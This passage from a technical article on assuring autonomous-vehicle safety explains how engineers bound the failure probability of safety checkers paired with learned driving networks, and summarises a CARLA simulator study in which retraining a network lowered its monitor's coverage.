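The advantage appears when engineers test the checker. Zhao and colleagues give an example loosely based on the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, six of which never failed. In the example, an assessor believes before testing that at least 22% of checkers built this way are perfect. The table shows how far failure-free testing reduces the upper limit on each doubt, with ε again set to one in a million.

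| Test demands without failure | Chance that the checker is not perfect | Chance that it is not quasi-perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| 100,000 | 76.0% | 74.1% |
| 10 million | 76.0% | 0.014% |

Even ten million successful tests barely reduce the doubt about whether a checker is perfect, because many of the remaining checkers could have a pfd too small for the tests to reveal. The doubt about whether it is quasi-perfect falls sharply once the number of tests is well above 1/ε.

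The choice of ε depends on how many demands the checker will face. If a reactor's checker faces 100 demands in its lifetime, a pfd of 0.0001 gives a 99% chance of no failures. A fleet of cars that meets a million obstacles a day for ten years faces 3.65 billion demands. To give the same 99% chance, ε would have to be about three in a trillion, which no feasible amount of testing could support. Quasi-perfection is therefore much more useful for systems that respond to rare emergencies than for everyday driving.

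A reviewer of the paper objected that assessors who are unwilling to state their full beliefs might be just as unwilling to state two or three limits, given the possible legal consequences. Zhao and colleagues reply that stating the limits is still much easier, and that an assessor who cannot supply them should not make the claim. The method therefore depends on evidence that engineers may not have. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* looks for such evidence in the operating records of earlier, similar systems.

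### Could a learned checker qualify?

Littlewood and Rushby want evidence for a small q that includes a formal specification of the critical property, a proof that the program satisfies it, and tests without any failure. A network that interprets camera images cannot have such a specification, and a proof is impossible without one.

Current learned checkers also make errors, often many. Once engineers know that a checker is imperfect, q is 1 and the bound becomes p × 1, which gives the checker no credit. One failure during the final assessment ends the claim that the checker may be perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel. Retraining the network would produce a different checker, for which the engineers would need new evidence.

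Perfection might be plausible for a very small network. Suppose the network receives only the vehicle's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle, and decides whether to brake. A sound verifier could check its decision against the stopping-distance formula for every possible input. But a programmer could write that formula in one line of code, so the network would offer no advantage. A learned checker is most useful for tasks that nobody can specify, such as recognising a red light, and perfection is least plausible for those tasks.

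Even the conventional lidar program qualifies only in part. Its code may be perfect at braking whenever the measured distance is too short, but the lidar may not detect a black tyre, so the channel as a whole does not stop for every obstacle. Engineers therefore also have to measure the channel's coverage.

### Measuring coverage

To measure coverage, engineers collect cases in which the component fails and count how many the checker catches in time. If it catches all n of them, they can claim with 99% confidence that coverage is at least c, provided that

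cⁿ ≤ 0.01.

To support a claim that the checker catches at least 95% of the component's failures, engineers need to test it on 90 failures without a miss. A claim of 99% requires 459. These failures take longer to collect when the component is more reliable, which makes the checker harder to measure. If the component fails 100 times in a million demands, the engineers need about 900,000 demands to collect 90 failures. If it is ten times as reliable, they need about nine million.

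Fault injection produces failures faster. Engineers remove an obstacle from the network's list, or freeze the list for a second, and see whether the checker stops the vehicle in time. They can do this thousands of times in a simulator, and the test includes the delays in the computers and brakes.

However, artificial failures may be easier to catch than real ones. In the earlier fog example, 10% of the network's failures occurred in fog, where the lidar program missed half of the obstacles instead of 1%, so its coverage was 94.1%. Suppose the lidar program has the same miss rates for obstacles that the network detects, and only 1% of all obstacles appear in fog. Engineers who remove obstacles at random will measure a coverage of about 98.5%, and four times as many real failures will get past the checker as they would expect from the test. They can correct this by injecting one failure in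 fog for every nine in clear weather, but they first have to know how the real failures are distributed.

Sometimes knowledge of the checker can replace part of this work. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* shows that, when a software channel is paired with a hardware-only channel, engineers can put an upper limit on the pair's pfd if they know the software's overall pfd and how the hardware's chance of failure varies between demands. For example, if random faults give the hardware at most a 2% chance of failing on any kind of demand, it will miss on average no more than 2% of the software's failures, whichever demands cause them.

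### A better controller and a less safe car

A checker's coverage figure applies only to the component it was measured with. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) examines how coverage changes as the component learns. In the CARLA driving simulator, a single neural network drove a car while a conventional program, the monitor, used lidar to detect obstacles and brake in an emergency. The researchers paired the same monitor with versions of the network saved at five stages of training.

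The researchers tested each stage in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The network first drove each route without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed every trip exactly, but let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before a crash. This isolated the monitor's effect, because both runs contained the same dangerous situation.

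The table shows averages over the four traffic levels, calculated from the published results.

| Training stage | Crashes per km, network alone | Monitor's coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.17 |

The monitor prevented crashes at every stage. However, between stages 2 and 5, the network's crash rate without the monitor fell by 31%, while its crash rate with the monitor rose by 13%. With extra vehicles on the road, the network had 26% fewer crashes without the monitor and 18% more with it. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, so a larger share of its remaining crashes were ones that the monitor could not prevent.

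An engineer who assumed that the coverage measured at stage 2 still applied at stage 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the actual rate of 0.174.

Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can occur and do not claim that it is common. Even at its best, their car crashed about once every two and a half kilometres without the monitor. They followed one network through one course of training, so another network or training run might have shown a different pattern. The replay method also meant that the monitor's false alarms could not cause accidents. In real driving, a better network might learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that trigger dangerous emergency braking. Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether using the monitor's alarms as training data would reduce the monitor's coverage further. That seems likely, because the network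 would learn to avoid the situations in which the monitor is useful.

### How coverage can fall faster than failures

The same effect can occur in a much more reliable vehicle. If retraining reduces a network's failures from 100 to 20 per million demands, but the checker's coverage falls from 95% to 60%, the failures that the checker misses rise from 5 to 8 per million demands.

| Per million demands | Before retraining | After retraining |
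|---|---|---|
| Network failures | 100 | 20 |
| Caught by the checker | 95 | 12 |
| Uncaught | 5 | 8 |

The network fails a fifth as often, but the vehicle has 60% more undetected failures. To keep undetected failures at five or fewer, the checker would have needed coverage of at least 75% (1 − 5/20).

Coverage can fall without making the vehicle less safe. If retraining had only removed failures, at most the original five could still get past the checker. If all five remained among the 20, coverage would be 75% and the vehicle would be as safe as before. For uncaught failures to rise to eight, the retrained network must fail on at least three demands per million that it used to handle correctly or on which the checker used to catch its failures. Engineers should therefore look for new uncaught failures as well as calculate the new coverage.

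### Why most alarms are false

When failures are rare, even a low rate of false alarms produces far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a network fails on 100 of a million demands, and its checker has 95% coverage and rejects 1% of acceptable outputs. The checker then raises

- 0.95 × 100 = 95 true alarms, and
- 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alarms.

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is true. A vehicle that meets 100 obstacles a day would make one needless stop a day and one justified stop about every 105 days. For half of the alarms to be true, the engineers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.0095%.

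A checker like this is still worth having if preventing one missed obstacle is worth more than about 105 needless interventions (9,999 / 95). After the retraining described above, the checker would raise only 12 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so preventing one missed obstacle would have to be worth more than about 833 needless interventions. A checker can therefore become harder to justify as the network improves, even if the checker's false-alarm rate stays the same.

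A false-alarm rate also needs a unit. A checker that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per check would produce 360 false alarms an hour. In the experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, the monitor raised a false alarm in 0.4% to 1% of the safe time steps. At ten steps a second, that is one every 10 to 25 seconds on average, although alarms in neighbouring steps may belong to the same event. The researchers counted any alarm more than two seconds before a crash as false, so some of these may have been useful early warnings.

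### Evidence for a system that keeps changing

The most direct evidence comes from testing the component and checker together. To show with 99% confidence that no more than five failures per million demands get past the checker, engineers must run about 920,000 test demands without an undetected failure.

Testing the network and the checker separately can take fewer demands than testing them together, but this depends on fault injection and on how closely the artificial failures resemble real ones. About 46,000 demands without failure would support a claim that the network fails no more than 100 times in a million. If the checker caught all of 90 failures, that would support a claim that it catches at least 95% of them. Multiplying the network's failure rate by the 5% the checker might miss gives the same five per million, with at least 98% confidence after adding the doubts in the two claims.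 Without fault injection, collecting 90 failures would take about 900,000 demands if the network does fail 100 times in a million.

Retraining makes both measurements out of date. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to assess the component and monitor together after every change to the learned component. For a new version of the obstacle network, the engineers could proceed as follows:

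1. Run the old and new networks on the same recorded drives and list every failure of each.
2. Recreate the new network's failures in a simulator with the checker active, and identify those that it misses.
3. Inject further failures of the same kinds, in the same proportions, to estimate coverage more precisely.
4. Drive the complete system in simulation and on a test track to count false alarms, since a network that drives differently may trigger the checker more often.
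5. Release the new version only if the results support the required limits on both undetected failures and false alarms.

The third step is necessary because an improved network leaves few failures to examine. If the checker catches 12 of 20 failures, the 95% confidence interval for its coverage runs from about 36% to 81%. This range includes the 75% needed to keep the vehicle as safe as before, so the recorded drives alone cannot show whether retraining has made it more dangerous. They also cannot show how the vehicle's surroundings would have responded to the new network's decisions, so the fourth step needs a simulator or a test track.

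Some evidence about a possibly perfect checker remains valid after the network is retrained. Changing the network does not introduce a dangerous fault into the checker's code, and the bound already assumes that an imperfect checker misses every failure. The engineers therefore have to measure p again but can keep their estimate of q, provided that the checker and the condition it enforces stay the same. They still have to test how well the lidar detects the obstacles that the new network misses, because that part of the checker's coverage can change even if its code does not.
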